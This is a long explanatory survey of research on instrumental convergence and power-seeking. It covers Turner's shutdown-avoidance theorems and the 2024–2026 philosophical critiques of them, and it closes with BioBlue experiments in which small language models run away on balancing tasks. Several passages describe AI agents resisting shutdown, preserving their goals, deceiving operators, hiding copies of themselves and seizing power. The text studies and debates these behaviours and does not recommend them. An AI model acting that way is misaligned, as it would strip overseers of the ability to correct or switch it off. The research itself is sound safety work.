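Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not assume goals are drawn at random. For any reward function, they counted its relabellings, which assign the same numbers to different states. Suppose a goal gives shutdown 10 and the three rooms 5, 3 and 0. Of the 24 ways to arrange these four numbers, 6 give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to a room, so the agent does best by taking the hall door, which leads to the rooms, in 18 of the 24. The counts are the same for any four different numbers.

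Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, among the relabellings of every reward function, at least as many satisfy the claim as satisfy its opposite. Since a tie is enough, "most" may mean only half, although they also gave conditions under which the opposite claim does not also hold for "most" reward functions.

One of their two main results holds at any discount rate. Suppose that everything the agent could do after taking action A has an exact counterpart among the things it could do after taking action B. Then, for most reward functions, B leads to at least as much POWER as A and is at least as likely to be optimal. The result requires that the agent has no other route to the places A and B lead to, that it has no way back after A, and that the counterparts match step by step. The two doors don't meet this last condition, because shutdown is one step away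 and the rooms are two steps away. They would meet it if the agent had to walk down a corridor before shutting down.

The other main result does not require the timing to match, but it covers only agents that care solely about their long-run average reward. Such an agent eventually settles into a state, or a pattern of states, that it can keep up forever. If one collection of these endings contains a counterpart for every ending in a separate collection, most reward functions favour finishing in the larger one. The underlying idea, as Turner put it on his website, TurnTrout, is that the best of a larger set of outcomes usually beats the best of a smaller set.

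When an agent has many states it could stay in forever, then for any one of them, most goals make it optimal to end up somewhere else. A robot cannot leave shutdown, so to end up anywhere else it must avoid shutdown altogether. It has no need to avoid the middle of a room, because it can stand there for a while and then leave. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost on the left would end the game and thousands of other endings can be reached by going another way, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the usual score.

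These results do not simply follow from the definition of power. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues built, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is optimal for two-thirds of random rewards. An agent that knows its goal may do best by taking a direct route to it, even if another route would give it more power.

### Agents that are not optimal

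No real machine has an optimal policy for anything as complicated as the world, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument also applies to agents without one if they are retargetable, meaning that a change in their settings can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. The settings could be a reward function or just a number from 1 to 6. Suppose a Pac-Man program walks into the ghost when the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The program has no goal and maximises nothing, but most of its settings keep Pac-Man alive. The theorem does not cover a program that walks into the ghost on every setting, because that program is not retargetable.

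If every setting that leads to death has *n* counterparts that lead to survival, and no two settings share a counterpart, then survival settings outnumber death settings by at least *n* to 1. In the two-door case *n* is 3, which again gives three-quarters. This improved on the 2021 theorems, which guaranteed only that at least as many settings lead to survival as to death.

Whether most goals favour survival depends on what the rewards are attached to. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves, one of which is climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If the reward depends only on the player's first move, each move is best for one-fifth of the relabellings, so most goals lead to death. If the reward instead depends on the situation much later, most goals lead down the ladder, because a living player can reach many more situations.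 Turner and Tadepalli thought that agents whose settings control only their immediate actions were less worrying, but also less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli also connected retargetability to progress in AI. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never leaves the game's first room, whatever the rewards. A better algorithm that could explore three more rooms would stay in the first if the key there were worth more than the sword elsewhere, and would leave if somebody swapped the two values. The two researchers speculated that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power. They thought the agents of 2022 did not resist shutdown because those agents were not competent enough to learn how. This may be right, but a more retargetable system should also be easier to direct toward accepting shutdown, if developers know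 which settings to change.

Turner's summary on TurnTrout describes the new results as "extremely broad" because they do not require an agent to see its whole environment or to have a finite number of options. In the paper, he and Tadepalli were more cautious, saying they did not yet see how to apply their theorem to a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states.

### Goals that fit the training

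Developers do not choose goals at random, and training rules out most of the possibilities. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only the goals that remain, which are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. Their example is from CoinRun, a game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

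Suppose a trained agent faces a situation unlike any in its training, and can either shut down or carry on. Training has not determined the rewards for these unfamiliar states, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit forever. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. After the swap, it can collect that same reward repeatedly by carrying on, so it avoids shutdown if it is patient enough.

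If there are *n* states the agent can revisit in this way, each goal that accepts shutdown has *n* counterparts that avoid it. Ignoring ties, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore avoid shutdown. With nine such states, the proportion is at least 90 per cent.

Krakovna and Kramar listed the assumptions behind this result. The agent has to learn a goal, and every goal that fits the training has to be equally likely. There must be a finite number of states and actions, and the agent must be patient. Rewards can't be negative, because an agent that expected only losses would have a reason to shut down. The new situation must never lead back to any state the agent met in training.

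The most doubtful assumption is that all these goals are equally likely. Countless strange goals also fitted the CoinRun training, such as reaching the end of familiar levels and walking in circles in new ones. The agent ran to the end in new levels too, which suggests that training favours simple patterns that carry over. If developers train a system to accept shutdown in thousands of varied situations, it may well accept it in the next one, but it may also have learned a simple pattern that fails there, as the CoinRun agent did. Krakovna and Kramar proved that good behaviour in training does not rule out avoiding shutdown later, but the 90 per cent figure is not an estimate for any real system.

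### Turner's doubts about his own theorems

In his June 2022 thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggested an agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with human ones. He already had doubts about designing AI around a goal to maximise. In a September 2021 interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, he called this an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI.

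Turner's main doubt was about the role of reward. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, but in practice rewards are scores that developers use to adjust a system during training. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that a system trained this way need not want reward. Suppose an AI could seize the button that delivers its rewards. If thoughts about getting rewards never led to a reward during training, training has not strengthened those thoughts, and the AI has no particular reason to press the button.

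Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually reach an optimal policy, which seems to contradict Turner. He replied that if reward were guaranteed to become a learner's goal, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict. Such proofs usually assume that the learner keeps trying every action, but a person who expects heroin to change what she wants can refuse to try it.

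*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a forum post written in response, accepts Turner's claims as "true and important". The qualification in its title is fair, since the researchers who build these systems aim for high reward even if the systems do not.

Turner later added warnings to some of his older work. In a note on TurnTrout above a post about the theorems, he calls treating reward functions as goals a misconception. He says he has not endorsed the post since 2024 because its speculation seems wrong, though its technical explanations are correct. Elsewhere on TurnTrout, he says he misdirected "thousands of hours" to proving theorems about power-seeking because he thought of AI systems as reward maximisers.

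His doubts concern what people can conclude from the theorems, not whether the proofs are correct. The theorems still describe an agent that has goals about outcomes, however it acquired them. But people cannot use the theorems to predict what a system will want if they simply assume that its goal is to maximise its training scores.

This objection applies less to the work on retargetability, because that work requires only that different training settings produce different behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli mentioned the problem in a footnote and suggested that changing the rewards would change a system's inner goals, much as changing what a person finds rewarding would change her priorities. That seems likely, but the *n*-to-1 count also requires that each way of training a system to accept shutdown has *n* counterparts that train it to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli did not prove this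 for systems trained on real tasks.

### What the proofs leave open

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that AI designers usually try to specify good rewards, so some relabellings are more likely than others. Suppose *n* goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown for every one that leads it to accept shutdown, but training makes each goal of the second kind *k* times as likely as each goal of the first. The agent then avoids shutdown with probability *n*/(*n* + *k*).

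| Avoiding goals for each accepting goal (*n*) | No help from training (*k* = 1) | *k* = 50 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 6% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.995% | 50% |

The theorems give *n* only after someone lists the states. Nobody knows *n* for an AI system with internet access, or *k* for current training methods. A system that has learned to accept shutdown as a general rule could have a very large *k*, because the rule would apply to all the unfamiliar situations at once.

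The counts also leave out how hard it would be to resist deactivation. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". In the two-door case the hall door is open, but a real system might have to deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer, and could get caught. Philosophers have since examined how much anyone can predict from such results, notably Tarsney in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) and Thorstad in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

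None of the theorems about POWER shows that agents will harm people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. Keeping options open can also protect things. By their reasoning, a robot crossing a room tends to avoid breaking a vase, because it can break the vase later but cannot unbreak it. Like breaking the vase, turning the Earth into paperclips would close off many options. The theorems can help explain why a paperclip maximiser would first protect itself and gain control, but it would then destroy the Earth because of its final goal.

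The proofs also don't settle whether an agent would expand into space. In the models that Turner and Krakovna used, the researcher specifies the possible states in advance, so a model of one planet implies nothing about other galaxies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent space travel by letting certain resources open up new regions. Their agent will take resources from a distant region if the trip yields more resources than it uses and the gain improves the agent's score. Whether a trip would yield that much depends on the physics of probes, which the theorem does not address. Their agent is also perfectly patient, because it cares only about the final state of the universe. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that discount the future, for which trips to other galaxies may not be worthwhile.

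## 2024–2026: philosophers test the step from usefulness to pursuit

The theorems on power-seeking describe what would serve an agent best, but the paperclip argument depends on a prediction of what machines will do. Between 2024 and 2026, several philosophers examined whether the first supports the second. Most of them found the inference weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom had supposed, though one defended part of it.

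### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence conflates a claim about what would be useful to agents with a claim about what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad separates the two and adds a third claim, which he thinks any argument for catastrophe needs.

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
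- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad wants his monthly salary because money helps with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because they would fail but also because most people find the idea unattractive. An agent with several goals weighs them against each other, so it may not seek power even when power would help with one of them.

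This objection does not apply to a paperclip maximiser, which has only one goal. It matters for the machines that developers are likely to build, which may have many goals. Having many goals does not make a machine safe, since all of them could be unrelated to people's welfare. To be safe, the machine needs at least one goal that weighs strongly enough against harming people.

Whether a penalty for disempowering humanity would deter a machine depends on how much the machine could gain from its other goals. Suppose it scores one point for every paperclip and loses a quadrillion points if it disempowers humanity. The iron in the Earth would make about 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips, so the gain could be two trillion times the penalty. Thorstad calls this kind of fault "rapid swamping". He contrasts it with the mild misalignment of a machine that values green tea slightly too much, and argues that people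 who predict catastrophe often give evidence for mild faults and then assume severe ones.

One of Thorstad's examples is Russell's story of a machine that must cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligence with this sole aim, and asked whether it would do the same. It answered that it would not, because the point of a cure was to prevent suffering. He also discusses a simple game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, and doubts that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a mistake.

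The conversation is weak evidence. It shows that the model can give the right answer in a chat, which few people now dispute, but a model that does so can still act differently when it has a task to finish. Thorstad's stronger point is that nobody has shown a goal going wrong on the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad has three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, the first of which he calls "premise shifting". The theorems concern avoiding shutdown. This explains why a machine already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but not why it would try to take over in the first place. The kind of power that the theorems measure is also harmless in itself, because it is the ability to achieve one's goals, which is as useful to an agent trying to save the whales as to any other.

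This objection separates the two motives too sharply. A machine that resists shutdown is already in conflict with the people who want to switch it off, and controlling them is one way to stop them. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if machines believed they had to disempower humanity completely to avoid shutdown. Usually, though, a machine would have less drastic options, such as hiding a copy of itself.

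The second objection is that if the theorems are the reason to believe in the threat, designers could easily remove it. For three-quarters of goals, a perfectly patient agent in the two-door example preferred the hall with three rooms to shutdown. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a place he calls Dreamland, which has many states, each a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland.

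If Dreamland has 97 states and the agent can stay in any of them, 97 of the 100 places where it could end up are in Dreamland. By the same count that favoured the hall, the Dreamland door is best for 97 per cent of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to those places. With 9,997 states, the figure would be 99.97 per cent.

Defenders of the theorems can accept this result, but then developers could make machines safe by offering them a Dreamland. Or defenders can say that an intelligent agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, and would treat Dreamland as a single dull option. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but points out that it gives up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

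Offering an agent a Dreamland would probably not work in practice. The model stipulates that nothing can disturb the agent there, whereas a real computer counting sheep would need electricity and might have a reason to defend its supply. But Thorstad is right about the counting of states. A paperclip maximiser gives every state in Dreamland a score of zero, because none of them contains a paperclip. The 97 per cent figure depends on including a huge number of goals that rank one way of counting sheep far above the rest. A modeller can therefore change the result simply by dividing one side into more states. Defenders could still plausibly argue that the outside world varies in more ways that might matter to an agent's goals than the inside of an idle computer does, but that is a claim about which goals machines are likely to have.

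The third objection is that counting relabelled goals reveals little about any actual agent. Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady who wants to cross the road. He assigns a value of 1 to helping her, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make one of the crimes the best choice. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because his character came from his genes and upbringing, not from a random assignment of values.

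Defenders can reply that humans share a long history of living together, whereas a machine's values come from a training process that nobody fully understands. Thorstad expects even imperfect training to lead a superintelligence to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Häggström's answer to Müller and Cannon applies here too, since a machine could reach that conclusion and not care. But Thorstad's example does show that we can't work out how likely training is to produce a bad goal by counting the possible ones.

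### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, concedes more to his opponents than Thorstad does. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that, without careful design, its desires are like a random draw from all possible desires. He has doubts about this, but asks whether Bostrom's conclusion would follow if it were true.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, yet he does not try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could get resources with far fewer drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about its desires. An agent that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible will not stop to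 develop new technology on the way to the shop.

In his model, a world is a complete history, including everything Sia does. Sia's desires give each world a number, higher for better. Gallow calls desires random if they meet three conditions:

1. The expected number is the same for every world.
2. A number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.
3. Learning the number for one world reveals nothing about the number for any other.

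Given any two actions, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either one. For any set of desires that favours action A over action B, flipping each number to the other side of the average gives an equally probable set that favours B by the same margin. Gallow also proves that if Sia has *n* options in a single decision, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three options, that minimum is 25 per cent.

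An agent with three or more options can still be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds three such biases, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest is a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain result is worth the same as that result, while an action with four equally likely results is worth their average, which tends to be closer to the middle. If the values of the results follow a bell curve, the value of the four-way action has half the spread of the certain one. The certain action is therefore more often the best option, and more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, their chances of being chosen are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, whereas with no bias each would have a one-in-three chance.

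The next bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires now, it is certain to choose *a* later. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever prize it currently prefers. There are then three possible histories: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. Each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, so Sia keeps its desires two-thirds of the time, even though some random desires include a wish to be changed. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

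The last bias, towards actions that allow more choices later, can be very strong. Suppose a different prize is offered each day for ten days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first day's prize is Sia's favourite one time in ten, so Sia waits 90 per cent of the time.

Gallow shows that this can work against survival and power, even though it may look like a bias towards them. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. There are eleven plans, which are to stop before any one of the ten rounds or to play them all. Ten of them begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent equally likely to follow any plan pulls it in the first round 91 per cent of the time, because doing so makes further choices possible, though it doesn't guarantee them.

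Gallow doubts that any of the three biases points towards human extinction. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to kill them all would depend on how they fought back, so it could leave more to chance than sparing them. Getting rid of people might also reduce the number of later choices, since other agents keep forcing new decisions on us. People could threaten Sia's desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others. Besides, an option can be more likely than an alternative and still be very unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either.

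### Twelve plans and an engine

Gallow's result about pairs of actions also covers long plans, provided that Sia chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it. Any plan that includes gathering resources is then exactly as likely to be better than a given plan that doesn't as it is to be worse. His critics can accept this and still believe in instrumental convergence, because they are asking how many of the *best* plans share a particular step, rather than comparing one plan with another.

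A small example shows the difference. A machine on a long straight track has three days. On the first day it can move one metre left, move one metre right, or build an engine. On each of the other two days it must move left or right, by one metre without the engine and by ten metres with it. Chance plays no part in the outcome. Each first step can be followed by four different pairs of moves, so there are twelve plans in total.

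Suppose the machine wants to end up as far as possible to the left or to the right, and we don't know which. Of any two plans that end in different places, one ends farther left and the other farther right, so each is preferred half the time, as Gallow's theorem implies. But the best plan for either direction starts with the engine, because the machine can get 20 metres away with it and only three without it. Two plans can therefore be equally likely to be preferred even when the best plans for both directions share the same first step.

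But the machine might not have that kind of goal. The table shows how likely the best plan is to start with the engine when the goal is chosen at random, using four different methods.

| What the machine wants | Chance that the best plan starts with the engine |
|---|---|
| Each of the twelve plans has its own unrelated value | 33% |
| Each final position has its own unrelated value | 43% |
| To end as near as possible to a random point within 100 metres | 89% |
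| To end as far as possible in a random direction | 100% |

The top row uses Gallow's assumption. With three possible first steps, 33 per cent means no bias towards the engine. The bias appears when the machine's preferences depend only on where it ends up, and becomes strong when it also gives similar results similar values.

Most goals we can name resemble the bottom two rows. Somebody who wants a million paperclips will be nearly as pleased with 999,999, but under Gallow's third condition, knowing the value of one total doesn't help predict the value of the other. His random desires are therefore a poor model of what training produces, and his failure to find a bias towards resources is weaker evidence than it looks. But the critics have had to assume something about the structure of the machine's goals, which supports Gallow's more general point that if we know nothing about what a machine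 wants, we have little reason to expect it to seek resources. The engine is also free of risk, whereas an untested technology would leave more to chance, which is a reason not to build it.

### Can a machine simply drop its goal?

The bias towards keeping one's desires supports Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that an agent will protect its goal. The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler object that this claim has what they call a timing problem. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Suppose a paperclip maximiser makes paperclips until noon, then drops its goal and stops. It never failed to take the means to a goal it had at the time, so it has not been irrational in this sense.

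Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's reply to Menezes answers part of this objection. If the machine has to press a button to delete its goal, it makes that choice before noon, while it still wants paperclips. Gallow's example with the two prizes works the same way, because Sia compares all three histories by its present desires.

The timing problem has more force when a goal changes without anyone deciding to change it. People lose interest in collecting stamps without ever choosing to, and they are not irrational for it. A machine's goal could fade in the same way after further training or a long series of small changes. A machine would have a reason to prevent this, as a student has a reason to leave her phone at home before going to the library, but it would have to foresee the change and be able to stop it. Rationality alone therefore does not guarantee that a paperclip maximiser will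 keep its goal.

### A reason to do one thing rather than another

Critics and defenders both say that resources "promote" most goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what that means. On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up her umbrella, unless it is so full of holes that it wouldn't help. On this view, Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.

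The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But philosophers have had trouble saying what it should be more likely than:

- *Than if the agent did nothing.* Suppose a university will give an applicant a job as long as he doesn't contact it again. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, but by this standard doing nothing can never promote anything.
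- *Than if the agent did not do this particular thing.* Suppose an email to either the head of department or the dean would get him the job, and he will write to one if he does not write to the other. By this standard, writing to the head of department does not promote his goal, although it makes success certain.
- *Than it was just before.* Suppose a lecturer will probably publish regularly, which gives her a 95 per cent chance of a permanent post. Allowing for the small chance that she publishes less, her overall prospects are 91 per cent. Publishing now and then would give her a 75 per cent chance, so by this standard it works against her goal, although publishing nothing would leave her with almost no chance.

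Sharadin solves all three problems by treating promotion as a comparison between two actions. Publishing now and then promotes the lecturer's goal compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. On this view, an instrumental reason is always a reason to do one thing rather than another.

Sharadin argues that this makes such reasons less alarming. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Nobody needs to avoid Brett because of this, since he will hardly ever face that choice. Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but that would be dangerous only if it had no other options. People could avoid that situation by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income.

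A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous much more often. But Sharadin denies that almost every goal supplies such a reason. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a million dollars will not help him more than one dollar would. He also argues that Bostrom's premise is not supported by another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better.

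The comparison between moderate and extreme resources is the right one, as the three agents in the earlier example show. Once they were well equipped, the theorem agent did best to stop gathering resources, while the paperclip agent went on. But Sharadin's definition fits the proof much better than the paperclips, because "as many paperclips as possible" is not a target that an agent either hits or misses. What matters is how many paperclips the agent can expect to make, and that number keeps rising with more iron.

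Whether "almost any goal" is accurate therefore depends on how many goals have no ceiling. Sharadin sees no reason to think that most of a superintelligence's goals would need extreme resources. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a machine with thousands of preferences would seek extreme resources if even one of them had no ceiling. This answer assumes something about the machine's preferences, and Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without any such assumption.

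### Four ways to have more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney tries to defend what is true in the convergence thesis. He thinks Thorstad and Gallow have shown that the thesis lacks support but have not refuted it. He also thinks the earlier theorems assumed too much about agents' goals or surroundings.

Tarsney's agents move through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in a fixed set of possible outcomes. A lottery is a list of those outcomes with a probability for each. At any point in the tree, an agent can bring about a range of lotteries through its choices from then on, and Tarsney defines power as the width of that range. His random agent maximises expected utility and cares about at least some differences between outcomes. Any assignment of values to outcomes is possible, and is exactly as likely as the same values reshuffled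 among the outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he does not require the value of one outcome to be independent of the others.

The strength of the convergence depends on how "wider" is defined. The table shows how a random agent chooses between two positions under each of Tarsney's four definitions.

| The stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and others besides | More than half the time |
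| The same, with room to improve on the weaker one's lotteries in every direction | Always (probability 1) |
| More lotteries, but only after swapping some outcomes for others | At least half the time |
| Room to improve in every direction, after such a swap | More than half the time |

Gallow had complained that it is trivial to call power useful if "power" just means being able to achieve one's ends at no cost. He wrote that free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney admits that his proofs are fairly elementary but thinks the results matter. The results imply that an agent may accept some risk to get into a stronger position, and under the definition in the second row, any random agent will do so if the risk is small enough.

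The results also cover more familiar goals. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had that lottery while alive by doing nothing, so survival never narrows its range. Free information cannot narrow it either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This result is closely related to a theorem by I. J. Good, who also described the intelligence explosion. Money, energy and computing power widen the range in every direction if they help with every end, but Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

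Real options are rarely so easy to compare, because nearly every choice opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do. His proof compares two kinds of influence over a lottery. Suppose four friends put the names of four films into a hat and will watch whichever they draw. One friend may either remove a film or add two slips for a film of her choice. Removing a film gives each remaining film a 1 in 3 chance. Adding two slips gives her chosen film a 3 in 6 chance and each of the others a 1 in 6 chance.

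If she dislikes only one film, removing it guarantees that she will enjoy the evening, while adding slips gives her a 5 in 6 chance. If she likes only one film, removing another gives her a 1 in 3 chance, while adding slips for the one she likes gives her a 1 in 2 chance. Neither option gives her more power in a sense that would predict her choice, which depends on whether she is easy or hard to please. Someone who knows nothing about her tastes cannot tell which she would choose.

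### Close to absolute power

The difficulty disappears for absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nobody will have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming very close to it is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about an agent with a good chance of controlling nearly everything, such as the first superintelligence Bostrom describes, which has no rival. It predicts much less about an agent among many others, where seizing power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

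The decision also depends on how well the agent is already doing. Suppose its best outcome has value 1, its worst has value 0, and it can expect *v* if it leaves things as they are. If a bid for absolute power brings the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise, its expected value is *p*, so the agent should make the bid only if *p* is greater than *v*. An agent with *v* = 0.95 would need a better than 95 per cent chance of success, while an agent with *v* = 0.1 would make the bid with an 11 per cent chance.

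A paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally and can use the rest of the reachable universe has a *v* close to zero as long as people confine it to Earth. A machine with more ordinary goals could also have a low *v* if people treated it badly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, describe people constantly destroying AI systems and replacing them with better models, taking their labour without payment, and routinely frustrating most of their goals. They argue that a desire for power or survival is more likely to end in catastrophe under those conditions. By the same reasoning, people could make a takeover less attractive by giving machines more of what they want, but only if there is a limit to how much they want.

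### Where defenders and critics agree

Defenders now accept much of what the critics say. Cappelen and colleagues agree that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries seek power without wiping out all their competitors. But they add that countries deter one another because their strength is roughly comparable, and that humanity might be unable to deter a superintelligence. They also grant Gallow's point that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. Tarsney does not claim that real machines will have random goals or that it will be hard to give them good ones.

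He also leaves open whether an agent that seeks power for itself will try to take it from others. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each will accept any topping another suggests. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. People have reason to fight over power only when they want different things and will not give way.

The critics do not claim to have shown that advanced AI is safe. Thorstad says only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Gallow allows that the biases he found may give some reason to worry. Both want evidence about the goals of real systems. A defender can welcome that demand, because the case for a paperclip maximiser depends on training producing a machine with unbounded goals that leave people out, not on machines having random desires.

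The two sides still disagree about how strong an argument must be before people should act on it. Thorstad thinks the attention governments have given to catastrophic risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney replies in effect that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". He thinks it is more useful to find out when such an agent would seek power even though it was unlikely to succeed and failure would have severe consequences.

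Cappelen and colleagues rely even less on convergence. They treat it as one of several reasons to doubt that people will succeed in aligning AI with human values, and break its contribution into three probabilities: that an AI will at some point seek power and self-preservation, that people will treat it very badly, and that catastrophe will follow if both happen. Invented figures of 50, 40 and 30 per cent would give a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe by this route, which shows how convergence could matter even if most agents never tried to seize power. The second probability depends largely on people's decisions.

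## 2025–2026: what experiments on language models show

Critics and defenders of instrumental convergence both want to know what goals real systems have, and since 2025 researchers have begun to investigate. They mostly study language models, which developers train to predict text and then adjust until the answers are useful. One way to test whether a model is as single-minded as a paperclip maximiser is to give it a task that calls for moderation.

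### Two levels to keep steady

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) gave four such jobs to two small commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step the model read the current state, all its earlier actions and the points they had earned, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

- *One steady level.* A level drifts up or down at random. The model can add to it but not subtract from it, and has to keep it within 10 units of a target.
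- *Two steady levels.* This is the same job with two levels that do not affect each other.
- *Two growing totals.* The model divides up to ten units a step between two totals. The larger a total is, the fewer points another unit earns, and the model loses points when the totals drift apart.
- *A harvest.* The model takes food from a stock that grows back faster when more is left, and loses points for harvesting unevenly.

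Both models easily kept a single level steady. With two levels, both tended to let one climb far above its target, often after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels well for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at almost every step and finished 227 units above the target of 100. In another, from step 31 it added five more units each time than the time before, with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units to a level that was already more than 10,000 too high. A model gains one point for each unit it adds but loses ten points for every unit between an out-of-range level and its target, so that step gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

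Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake with the growing totals. It divided its ten units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the same total, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the task's formula, its last ten units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 if added to the smaller total, and by then the imbalance was taking 460 points off its score at each step. Telling the models in advance that they had to balance the totals helped, but in one run GPT-4o mini still put everything into one total from step 6 onwards.

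Neither model showed runaway behaviour in the harvesting task. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed the stock's regrowth. GPT-4o mini settled into taking two, three and four units in rotation while the stock stood at its maximum of 20. It could have taken five units at every step without shrinking the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often the models failed. They found the failures by reading the logs, chose the clearest ones as illustrations, and published the raw data so that others can count them. Some runs went well to the end, and many went well for tens of steps. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in a forum post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, that models usually did not recover once they slid into a runaway pattern.

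Pihlakas and Kuriakose think that the failures resemble a runaway optimiser and are not mere confusion. The resemblance is limited, though.

A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it achieves its goal so effectively, whereas GPT-4o mini was losing hundreds of thousands of points. It was not maximising the number of units added either, since the task set no upper limit on additions and the model could have entered a million straight away.

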